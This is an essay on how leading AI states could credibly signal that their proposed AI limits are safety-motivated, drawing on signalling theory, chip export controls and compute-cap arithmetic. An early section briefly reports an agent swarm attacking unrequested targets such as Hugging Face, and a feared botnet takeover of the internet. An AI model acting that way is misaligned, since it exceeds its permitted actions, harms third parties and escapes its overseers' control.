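# Costly signals that leading AI states could send to show their safety motives are sincere

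## Why do other states doubt that AI limits are about safety?

Some governments and companies in the countries that lead in artificial intelligence (AI) have called for limits on its most advanced forms, arguing that these systems could do great harm. Most such limits achieve little unless other countries also accept them. Many of those countries suspect that the leaders mainly want to stay ahead. Because they can't observe motives directly, they have to judge them by what the leaders do.

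A dispute in September 2026 showed this suspicion. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. In the same essay, he asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China and wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not end the United States' lead. Within two days, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman spoke of fear-mongering, and the state-run newspaper Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

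### The states and the limits

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An incumbent state is one whose companies or agencies already build them. The United States is the main incumbent, though states further behind see China as one too. A sceptical state is one that suspects an incumbent of proposing AI limits for its own advantage.

One proposed limit is a licensing rule, under which a developer needs a government's permission to train or release a powerful model. Another is a compute cap, which forbids training runs above a certain size. A halt on training stops them altogether for a time. Rules like these often apply only above a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). Chip export controls instead restrict domestic sellers in order to limit foreign buyers' access to chips.

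Any of these limits can serve safety or advantage, and the rule would be worded the same either way. A cap that delays dangerous systems also stops the second-place country from overtaking the leader, and a rule that keeps chips from a rival's army also keeps them from its software industry.

The United States already applies export controls to China. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which American companies design and factories in Taiwan mostly make. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on technology policy, explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in October 2025 that training depends on total computing power, which is the quality of the chips multiplied by their number. A country can therefore partly make up for worse chips by using more of them. This is why the controls cover both the finished chips and the machines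 that China would need to make good ones in quantity. McGuire said that Huawei's best chip at the time came close to Nvidia's H100 on paper but probably performed much worse in practice, and that Huawei had little room to improve because its manufacturing had stalled at an older process.

The policy took shape under President Biden. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* calls it containment and traces it partly to a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. Anyone who believes this will find it hard to separate safety motives from the pursuit of advantage, even in their own mind.

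### What Amodei asked for

Two developments had influenced Amodei. AI systems were doing more and more to build their successors, and he thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The best-known victim was the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

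Amodei's first proposal for American labs was that each frontier company let a team of independent evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other companies.

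He also wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some forms of this would be legally difficult and would need government support. Because laws take time, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. Companies could keep training models, but would take long enough over each one to make it safe and let the evaluators confirm that it was. He hoped this would gain a year or two before models reached critical capability levels.

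Amodei asked fairly little of China. In the last step of his plan, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance. He asked Washington for the measures that would affect China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that it "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", along with a call to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. According to The Indian Express, he also backed stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

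American labs would help write their own limits, while China would have no say in the measures aimed at it. Those measures would apply whether or not China agreed to slow down.

### Beijing's reply

On 14 September, a Reuters reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, Guo replied briefly that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI. He called for open and inclusive development of the technology and did not mention Amodei or chips.

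The Global Times was blunter. Its editorial granted that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety. But The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that the editorial described the true agenda as curbing China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and shutting China out of global AI governance. The Global Times also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of somebody losing control of an AI system. On the same day, Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, published his own essay. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that he accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

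China's commerce ministry also spoke that week of an American bid for hegemony or monopoly in AI. Stan presents the remarks as a reply to Amodei, but WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) links them to an advisory in which the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation. If WYSO is right, the remarks are weaker evidence of how Beijing took the essay.

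### Restrict first, negotiate afterwards

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan cites, pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation but wants to slow China down in the meantime. In WYSO's coverage, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same problem. If Washington restricts China's access to computing power while seeking its help on frontier safety, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

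The order of events strengthens this complaint. If the United States restricts China's computing power before proposing that everybody slow down, its lead is already secure when talks begin. An agreement to advance at the same pace would roughly preserve that lead. If the talks failed, the controls would remain and the lead would probably grow. The United States would give up nothing in either case. A government that cared only about its lead would choose the same sequence, so the sequence is no evidence that the United States cares about anything else.

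Anthropic's own statements give some support to the suspicion that AI limits are meant to protect an American lead. In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic urged the United States and its allies to act against chip smuggling and distillation while it was still possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, had been franker about commerce the year before. He said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that American hardware should not power Chinese data centres, either to help them reach the frontier or "to compete with U.S. companies". Amodei also supported export controls long before he supported a slowdown. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost, he called the controls more "existentially important" than ever.

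Even sympathetic readers noticed that the Anthropic CEO's plan for an AI slowdown asked the front-runner to risk little. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, remarked that pacing need not compromise Western dominance because China is too far behind. Elon Musk, who endorsed the CEO's essay, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That kind of slowdown would not reassure a rival, because the lab could still use the stronger model itself.

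### Why Amodei joined the two demands

Amodei's defence starts from the claim that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026) summarises the reasoning he had given in a letter of 27 July. He argued that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own citizens with extreme severity, and that China, which makes few advanced chips of its own, cannot build models stronger than America's without American hardware. After the September essay, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

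On these premises, the controls make a slowdown possible, because a leader can ease off with a lead of a year or two but not with a rival close behind. Anthropic's May paper adds that a large lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still combines the two policies, restating the last step of the plan as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

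This position is coherent, and someone who fears both runaway AI and Chinese power could hold it sincerely. But it can only persuade people who already think an American lead is much safer than a Chinese one, and the Chinese government will not think so. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard, an American critic who accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to confer one. In a letter to the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argues that it is unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and "militarily existential" and then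 expect it to negotiate.

Amodei has some defense against the charge of restricting first and negotiating later, since he wrote that the steps of his plan need not come strictly in order, and Anthropic took on the embedded evaluators without conditions. But the United States had adopted its chip controls under Biden, well before Amodei proposed a slowdown, so in practice the restriction came first. People outside China also wonder about the motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, though he allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine.

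Stan observes that Chinese officials treated a blog post by Amodei, a chief executive, as if it were White House policy. President Trump weakened Amodei's case on 14 September, when he called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" and said that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* finds this winner-takes-all outlook among policymakers and most think tanks in Washington. The United States had therefore already adopted the half of Amodei's programme that restrains China, while the half that restrains American labs was a private proposal that the president had rejected. A sceptical government that judged the United States only by its actions would have seen the chip controls and no slowdown.

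Even the chip controls may change. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said that Washington could bargain over them with China or enforce them robustly, but that some middle path was more likely than either. If Washington traded chips for unrelated concessions, it would be harder to argue that safety had been the reason for withholding them.

### Three kinds of sceptic

China is a close rival to the United States, with capable developers whose models, The Korea Times notes, are by some measures as good as American ones. A limit that froze present positions would therefore take away its chance to win the race. Lee thinks each government wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. Beijing's complaints should be discounted somewhat, because a government that simply wanted the chips would make the same complaints as one that honestly doubted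 American motives.

States far behind in AI worry instead that limits would make their position permanent. A country with no frontier developer loses nothing this year under a compute cap, but it may lose the chance of ever having one. Most of what is heard internationally about this fear comes from Beijing. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026*, the spokesman describes a "yawning gap between the North and the South" and says that 29 countries have signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. The signatures show that those governments want a place in some international body for AI, but not that they distrust safety limits, and China is not a neutral source. Four days earlier, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin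 Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, he was asked about claims that China was itself courting poorer countries to dominate AI. He answered that China opposes "technological blockade", but a country with neither chips nor models may see little difference between the two leading AI states.

America's allies mostly share its worries about China, but they stand to lose business from AI limits. Chhabra names Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan as partners in the chip supply chain, so their companies can lose customers when controls on China tighten. Their AI developers would be subject to the common standards that Amodei wants for democratic countries, which the leading American labs would presumably have the largest part in drafting. Allied firms that rely on American models also have reason to be nervous. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts how a US Commerce Department order in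 June 2026 restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest model. These concerns are inferred from the allies' position more than from what their governments have said.

These states all learn almost nothing about a leading state's motives from its request for limits. A safety-motivated state, which fears the harm that AI could do, would make the request, but so would a protectionist state, which wants to hold its rivals back. The protectionist state would also give the same speeches about catastrophe, since speeches require little sacrifice. To show that its safety motives are sincere, a leading state would have to do something that a protectionist state would not.

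## What makes a signal of motive believable?

Employers have a similar problem when they hire. They can't see how productive an applicant will be, and they can't rely on what applicants say, because every applicant has a reason to claim to be good. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that employers can learn about productivity from something applicants do, such as getting an education, only if it costs productive applicants less than unproductive ones. Political scientists later applied the idea to governments, mostly to explain when a threat of war is credible. It can also help a sceptical state judge why an incumbent wants AI limits.

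### Spence's job applicants

Spence imagined two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. In his example, education makes nobody more productive. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y in money and effort, but costs the more productive workers only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has at least a required amount of education, y*, and 1 to everybody else.

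A less productive worker keeps 2 − y* after meeting the education requirement, y*, and gets 1 by ignoring it, so these workers ignore it if y* is above 1. A more productive worker keeps 2 − y*/2 after meeting it, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. So if y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers meet the requirement. The employer's guess about who has the education is then correct, and he has no reason to change it.

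If education cost both groups the same, everyone would get it or nobody would, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma. A difference in costs is therefore necessary, but Spence showed that it is not sufficient. Suppose workers can buy education only in amounts of one or three units. One unit is too little to deter the less productive workers, and three units cost the more productive ones 1.5, which is more than the extra wage, so no education requirement would separate the two groups.

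He also found that a diploma requirement can last even though employers learn nothing from it. If employers assume that anyone without a diploma is unproductive, both groups may get one to avoid looking unproductive. Safety pledges by AI states could end up the same way. Every incumbent would make them because refusing would look suspicious, and nobody would learn which incumbents were sincere.

### Two kinds of incumbent

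In the version for AI limits, the incumbent takes the applicant's place and is either safety-motivated or protectionist. Either kind gains something if other states believe that it is safety-motivated, since they are then more likely to accept its limits. Call the value of being believed B and the cost of the signal c. The signal separates the two kinds when

- B is greater than c for the safety-motivated state, so that it sends the signal, and
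- B is less than c for the protectionist state, so that it does not.

B consists of different things for the two states. A safety-motivated state wants others to build AI more carefully, which they may not do while they feel threatened. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Brundage expects more corner-cutting on safety if countries and companies can't show one another that their AI work is no threat. A protectionist state wants its rivals to accept limits that keep them behind.

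The costs differ because the two states value different things. A measure that slows the incumbent's own labs and gives up part of its lead might mean a loss of 8 for either kind of state. The safety-motivated state gets 6 of this back because it wanted its labs to be more careful anyway, so its net cost is 2, while the protectionist state bears the full 8. Each state's choice then depends on B, which is the same for both in the table.

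| Value of being believed (B) | Safety-motivated state (cost 2) | Protectionist state (cost 8) | What other states learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would lose 1, so does not send | Would lose 7, so does not send | Nothing |
| 5 | Gains 3, so sends | Would lose 3, so does not send | The incumbent's motive |
| 10 | Gains 8, so sends | Gains 2, so sends | Nothing |

With these costs, only a sincere state sends the signal when B is between 2 and 8. Above 8, protectionist states send it too, so a sceptical state learns nothing from seeing it. This is a problem for anyone hoping to secure a grand bargain with one dramatic gesture, because the more other states would concede to an incumbent they trusted, the more a protectionist incumbent would give up to win their trust.

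B may also be higher for the protectionist state. Patell and Guest (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026) think this is likely if AI could give one country overwhelming power, because a state that planned to dominate its rivals would have the most to gain from calming them first. If B is 5 for the safety-motivated state but 10 for the protectionist one, both send the signal even though their costs are still 2 and 8.

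A sincere state may also decline to send the signal because its cost is too high. The figure of 2 fits a safety-motivated state that does not much mind losing some of its lead. Amodei minds a great deal, because he thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. A government that shared his view might put its own cost at 6. With B at 5, it would not send the signal, and outsiders could not tell it apart from a protectionist state. So a signal that requires an incumbent to give up its lead can fail to identify governments that fear both runaway AI and a rival's power. Some of the people who most want AI limits in Washington seem to have both fears.

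### Why expense alone proves nothing

China learns little about American motives from the sales that American chipmakers lose because of the export controls, however large those losses are. A defender of the controls could call the losses a sacrifice for the sake of safety, but a government that wanted only to hold China back would accept the same losses.

Spending on safety can have the same weakness. Suppose a large laboratory for testing AI models costs a government 4, whatever its motive. If B is 5 for both kinds of state, both build it, and if B is 3, neither does. If B differs between them, only one might build it, but that one could be the protectionist state. For example, if the laboratory costs 6 and B is 5 for the safety-motivated state and 9 for the protectionist one, only the protectionist state would build it, and a sceptical state that took this as proof of sincerity would be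 mistaken.

Some safety measures benefit the state that takes them by more than they cost. Spence noted that if education raised productivity enough relative to its cost, everyone would get a lot of it and it might stop working as a signal. Better protection against the theft of AI models, which Amodei asked for, is probably such a measure. It may well make the world safer, but any incumbent would want it whatever its motives.

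A costlier signal does not always work better. In Spence's example, raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts the workers no better and only makes the productive ones spend more. A sceptical state that keeps asking for larger sacrifices may likewise learn nothing extra, and at some point the sincere incumbent will refuse. The available measures might also all cost too little or too much to reveal the incumbent's motive. Suppose that an incumbent can either publish safety reports, at a cost of 1 if it is safety-motivated and 4 if it is protectionist, or open every data centre to foreign inspectors, at a cost of 6 or 24. If B, the benefit of being believed, is 5, both kinds of incumbent would publish the reports and neither would let the inspectors in, so only a measure of intermediate cost would separate them.

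### When the signal is noisy

Governments are less predictable than the states in this model. A president who sincerely wants to bind American labs may fail to get a law through Congress. A protectionist government may pass the same law because voters demand it, or because it misjudged how much the law would hurt its interests. A sceptical state can therefore only estimate how much more likely a sincere government is than a protectionist one to pass such a law.

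Take a sceptical state that puts the chance that an incumbent is safety-motivated at 0.3. It thinks that a safety-motivated state would send the signal with probability 0.7 and a protectionist state with probability 0.2. Out of 100 such incumbents, 30 would be safety-motivated, and 21 of those would send the signal. Of the 70 protectionist ones, 14 would send it. The chance that a sender is safety-motivated is then

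0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6.

Nine safety-motivated incumbents and 56 protectionist ones would not send the signal. If the sceptical state sees nothing, its belief falls to

0.3 × 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.65, or about 0.14.

Now suppose that the signal is easier to fake, so that a protectionist state sends it with probability 0.6. Then 42 protectionist incumbents send it along with the 21 sincere ones, and belief rises only to

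0.21 / (0.21 + 0.42) = 0.21 / 0.63, or about 0.33.

That is barely above the starting point of 0.3, although the safety-motivated state behaves as before. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities of sending the signal, which was 3.5 in the first case and less than 1.2 in this one.

The observer's starting belief matters too. With the original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, an ally that began at 0.6 would rise to 0.84 after the signal, while a rival that began at 0.05 would rise only to about 0.16. The ally would be fairly sure the incumbent was sincere and the rival would still think it very probably protectionist, though both would have reasoned correctly.

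For the state that began at 0.3, a second signal of the same quality would raise the probability that its motives are sincere from 0.6 to 0.84. This holds only if a protectionist state that faked the first signal is no more likely than other protectionist states to fake the second. In practice, a government that has decided to pose as safety-motivated will probably fake both. A combination of measures is most convincing when each would hurt a protectionist state in a different way.

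Failing to send a signal is also ambiguous. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* models crisis bargaining in which a strong state may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise if war breaks out, so the absence of a costly signal does not clearly prove weakness. A safety-motivated state could similarly refuse foreign inspection because it feared espionage. If that fear lowered its probability of sending the signal from 0.7 to 0.3, a refusal would reduce the sceptical state's belief that it is safety-motivated only from 0.3 to about 0.27.

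A sceptical state has to guess how likely each type of government is to send a given signal. Spence's employer hires many people and later learns how productive each one is, so experience corrects his beliefs. A sceptical state deals with only one or two incumbents and may not learn their true motives for decades. Spence also noted that employers never have to revise their beliefs about levels of education that nobody chooses, because they get no data on them. Similarly, a Chinese official who is sure that any American offer of inspection would be a trick can keep believing it as long as Washington makes none. If Washington did make an offer, he and an American official could still disagree about how likely a protectionist government was to do the same, and they would have no record of past cases to settle the matter.

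### Four ways of paying

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can show other states what they really want. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. In Fearon's account, they suffer audience costs, the punishment a leader's own public inflicts for backing down. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilising troops.

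In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that sunk costs and tied-hands costs differ both in when they arise and in whether they depend on the sender's later actions. The sender incurs sunk costs immediately, whatever it does afterwards, but incurs tied-hands costs later, and only if it breaks its word. Varying these two features separately gives four combinations, and Quek called the two new ones installment costs and reducible costs.

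| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | Example for AI limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to hold domestic labs to a compute cap |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Building a national laboratory to test AI models |
| Installment costs | Later, often year after year | No | Paying for permanent monitoring of chips in data centres |
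| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: the sender recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Leaving money or chips with a third party, which returns them if the limit holds |

Tying hands, or making a promise that carries a penalty if broken, looks ideal for a sincere state because it expects to keep the promise and avoid the penalty. A protectionist state that meant to break the promise would have to expect the penalty. The signal therefore works only if a protectionist state would want to break the promise. Such a state would gladly promise never to leave a treaty that kept its rivals behind, and it would keep that promise. The pledge has to concern something a protectionist state would later be tempted to do, such as exempting its own labs, and the penalty must outweigh what the state would gain by doing it.

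Sunk costs, by contrast, don't require anyone to trust the sender to pay later, because the money is already spent. As with the testing laboratory, though, a protectionist state may be as willing to spend it as a sincere one. Purely sunk costs are also rare, as Fearon said. Mobilising troops costs money, but it also makes victory more likely, which changes what the state will want to do next.

Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost, which he estimates at about $260 million a year for one NATO base. The sender may stop paying unless stopping would cost as much as continuing. An incumbent that promised to fund AI monitoring for ten years could cancel the funding after the next election. Quek concludes that such installment costs may need some form of hand-tying to support them.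 For AI monitoring, that could be a treaty that obliges the state to keep funding it.

Quek's examples of reducible costs come from threats of war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. The evacuation was costly at the time, but it would have made a war less costly to the United States, so the threat to fight became more credible. When Quek tested the four mechanisms on American adults, only reducible costs made a threat more credible even when the costs were small.

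An incumbent that proposes AI limits wants to reassure other states, so it should put up money that it gets back only if it keeps to the limits. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States place assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it breaks its commitment. They admit that governments have hardly any experience with such arrangements.

Most real measures combine several of these mechanisms. A law that put foreign inspectors in American data centres would require buildings and staff at the start, money every year, and a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Quek advises examining each cost of such a measure separately, since one may be convincing when the rest are not.

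Hand-tying can also matter to a state that has learned nothing about motives. Martin (2010) observes in *International Institutions* that scholars now usually treat commitment and signalling as alternative ways for international institutions to influence states. A signal reveals what a state already wanted, while a commitment changes what it will find worth doing later. If a treaty makes cheating on a compute cap ruinous, a protectionist incumbent will respect the cap about as well as a sincere one. A sceptical state can then worry less about why the incumbent signed, but it would still have to ask whether the cap favours the incumbent. If the cap is unfair, a reliable commitment to it would make the problem worse.

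### The same mechanisms in AI policy

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four mechanisms to AI. It classed votes in international bodies and public promises to test AI models as tying hands. Sunk costs include licensing rules for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities. Continuing verification of AI systems and tools to account for the use of chips in data centres are installment costs. Reducible costs include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can more easily understand. Such investments cost money at first but may repay it later.

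This classification helps identify when a cost falls due, but not who would find it hard to bear. For example, requiring every developer to have a licence imposes costs from the start, but large established labs can usually afford them better than newcomers can. A protectionist government might be happy to impose such a rule at home and then press other countries to copy it. CSET also defines a costly signal as one for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. That definition fits tying hands, but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down.

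CSET examined three cases: military AI and autonomous weapons, American support for "democratic AI", and private companies' release of large language models. Democratic AI means building human rights, civil liberties and privacy into the technology. CSET thinks the United States sends a strong message by supporting it, but may alienate partners who do not share these values and invite accusations of hypocrisy. Limits on AI carry the same risk. When Amodei proposed that democracies first agree on standards among themselves, he may have reassured American allies, but he also gave Beijing a reason to feel excluded.

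The case about language models compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card, a document on a model's risks and safety testing, when it launched GPT-4. But ChatGPT's earlier release had set off what looked like a race among companies, and Google created a fast track through its internal product reviews. The race drew attention away from the system card, even though OpenAI had not meant that release as a statement of intent. The US government has a similar problem, because sceptical governments will read any American safety proposal alongside the chip controls.

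Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. *Decoding Intentions* treats the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost that made its safety commitments more credible. Amodei, who is not a neutral source on his own company, has since said that the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. If so, the decision turned out to be very expensive. But its value as evidence of motive depends on the cost Anthropic expected when it decided, and few people then knew how popular chatbots would become. A company that cared only about profit might also have waited if it thought the market was small.

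CSET warns that the receiver can misread a signal. Officials may not know enough about a technology to judge how costly a concession is. According to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, companies may also understand costs differently from governments and from companies in other countries, and some acts that look like signals are unintentional. CSET recommends that governments run tabletop exercises with allies and rivals, in which officials play through an imaginary crisis, to learn beforehand how the others interpret their moves.

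CSET thinks messages from government and companies can be powerful when they agree. In September 2026 they conflicted, and even a careful observer in Beijing would have struggled to tell whether Amodei or Trump spoke for the United States.

### Four tests

The following tests can be applied to any measure that an incumbent might offer as proof of its motives.

1. What would it cost a protectionist state? The cost has to be larger than what that state would gain from being believed, and it has to take away something that a protectionist state wants, above all its lead.
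2. What would it cost a safety-motivated state? If the measure is too expensive for a sincere government, nobody will send the signal. A measure that also makes the incumbent's own AI safer has an advantage, since a sincere government gets part of the cost back.
3. Can outsiders observe it? They need to see that the incumbent took the measure and that it is still carrying it out. This often conflicts with security, because the more an incumbent shows, the more a rival can learn about its technology.
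4. How easily can the incumbent undo it? Suppose that a measure would cost a protectionist state 8 over ten years, in equal yearly amounts, and that being believed is worth 5. If the state can cancel after one year and keep most of what it gained, it pays only 0.8, and faking becomes worthwhile.

An incumbent cannot always do well on all four. A measure that is hard to undo deters a protectionist state, but it is also riskier for a safety-motivated one, which may later discover that the limit was badly designed or that a rival is cheating.

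The American chip controls do well on the second and third tests but badly on the other two. A safety-motivated government that believes a Chinese lead would be dangerous gives up little by adopting them. Outsiders can observe them easily, because Washington publishes the rules and Chinese buyers notice at once when they can't get chips. But a protectionist government also gives up little that it cares about, so both kinds of government would adopt them. And Washington could loosen the controls whenever it wanted something else from Beijing.

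## What would it prove to bind domestic labs by the same limits?

If Washington put its own labs under the limits it asks of others, they would lose the freedom that the chip controls leave them. A protectionist government would mind this more than one motivated by safety, so equal treatment is an obvious test of motive, and sceptical states could fairly ask for it first.

The same rule can affect a country that already has the world's largest model very differently from one that does not. How much an equal limit burdens the leading country depends on where the limit is set and what happens to existing models.

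### One cap, different results

Suppose the largest training run in the leading country has used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest in a second country, the entrant, has used 5 × 10²⁵. Suppose also that each country's largest run grows fivefold every year. With no limit, the leader's largest run stays ten times the size of the entrant's, and the entrant reaches any given size about 1.4 years after the leader.

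Suppose that both agree to ban new runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but leave existing models in use. The entrant can grow for about five months before it reaches the limit. The leader can't train above the limit either, but it keeps its model of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its advantage shrinks from tenfold to fivefold, then stays there for as long as the ban lasts. This could suit a protectionist state very well, because the ban would stop the entrant from ever catching up. Without the ban, the entrant would draw level in about 3.3 years if its runs were growing tenfold a year instead of fivefold.

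Under a common cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, by contrast, the leader has to stop growing after about 0.4 years. The entrant reaches the cap after about 1.9 years, which closes the gap in training compute completely. A state that cared mainly about its lead would be very reluctant to hold its labs at the cap for well over a year while a rival caught up.

A protectionist state might sign anyway. After a year and a half, the entrant's largest run would be about 5.6 × 10²⁶, little more than half the size of the leader's. The state could enjoy other states' trust until then and leave the agreement before the entrant caught up. Signing alone would therefore be fairly weak evidence of sincerity. Sceptical states would learn more if the leader was still obeying the cap late in the second year.

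The strictest version also withdraws existing models above the cap. A cap of 10²⁷ would leave nothing to withdraw, but under a cap of 10²⁶ the leader would have to go back to a model of the size it trained a year earlier, and the entrant would catch up in about five months. The leader would immediately lose products as well as advantage, so a protectionist state would almost certainly refuse. A sincere state might refuse too if it feared what the entrant would do as an equal.

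| Rule | Leader's largest usable model after two years (FLOP) | Entrant's | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | Tenfold |
| No new runs above 10²⁶, existing models stay | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Fivefold |
| Common cap of 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | None |
| Common cap of 10²⁶, larger models withdrawn | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | None |

These figures hold only if the entrant can get the chips it needs. If export controls limited its growth to a doubling each year, it would take about 4.3 years to reach a cap of 10²⁷. So an American offer of a common cap would be worth much less to China if the chip controls stayed in place, and a protectionist government might offer the cap for that reason.

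The example also ignores differences in how well labs use their computing power. Labs keep many training methods secret. If the leader's methods got three times as much out of each operation, its model at the cap would be about as good as one the entrant trained with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The cap would not limit that advantage or the computing power a country uses to run its models. A country with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies of an equally good model, or let each copy work longer on a problem.

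Even the way a cap counts training compute can favour one side. A cap that counted only the original training would help whichever country was better at later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's new frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, counts those stages too, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

### Rules that large firms can afford

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation. The American economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because the laws closed legal liquor shops for the day. Politicians could please both groups while giving only the moral argument in public.

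An AI rule could work the same way. If a compulsory safety audit cost $10 million a year, a lab with annual revenue of $20 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up with $50 million would lose a fifth of its revenue. The large lab might therefore support the audit even if it cared nothing about safety. There are signs of such an alliance in Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, named disclosure, transparency and outside auditing as measures that both large developers and safety advocates already support. Their shared support makes these measures easier to pass, but it also suggests that the large labs don't expect to be hurt much by them.

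Some Americans suspect that a slowdown would serve the large labs too. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that plaintiffs sued the four companies in September 2026 for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The allegation doesn't prove anything about the companies' motives, but the risk of such lawsuits makes it harder for labs to agree on limits among themselves. A slowdown that applied to all of them would therefore probably have to come from the government.

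The best reply to Yandle's point is that one can often tell whom a rule serves from its details. A company trying to keep newcomers out would want the expensive duties to apply to everybody. New York's law applies most of them only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a lawyers' summary from before the final amendments, predicted that start-ups would fall outside the law altogether. By contrast, the ban in the example above exempts the leader's existing model.

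Foreign governments would probably worry more about exemptions for the incumbent's own agencies. The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. A state legislature could hardly regulate the American military anyway, but the same exemption in a national or international limit would let the incumbent stop everyone's companies while continuing the work in its own defence laboratories. A protectionist state would give up very little by accepting such a limit.

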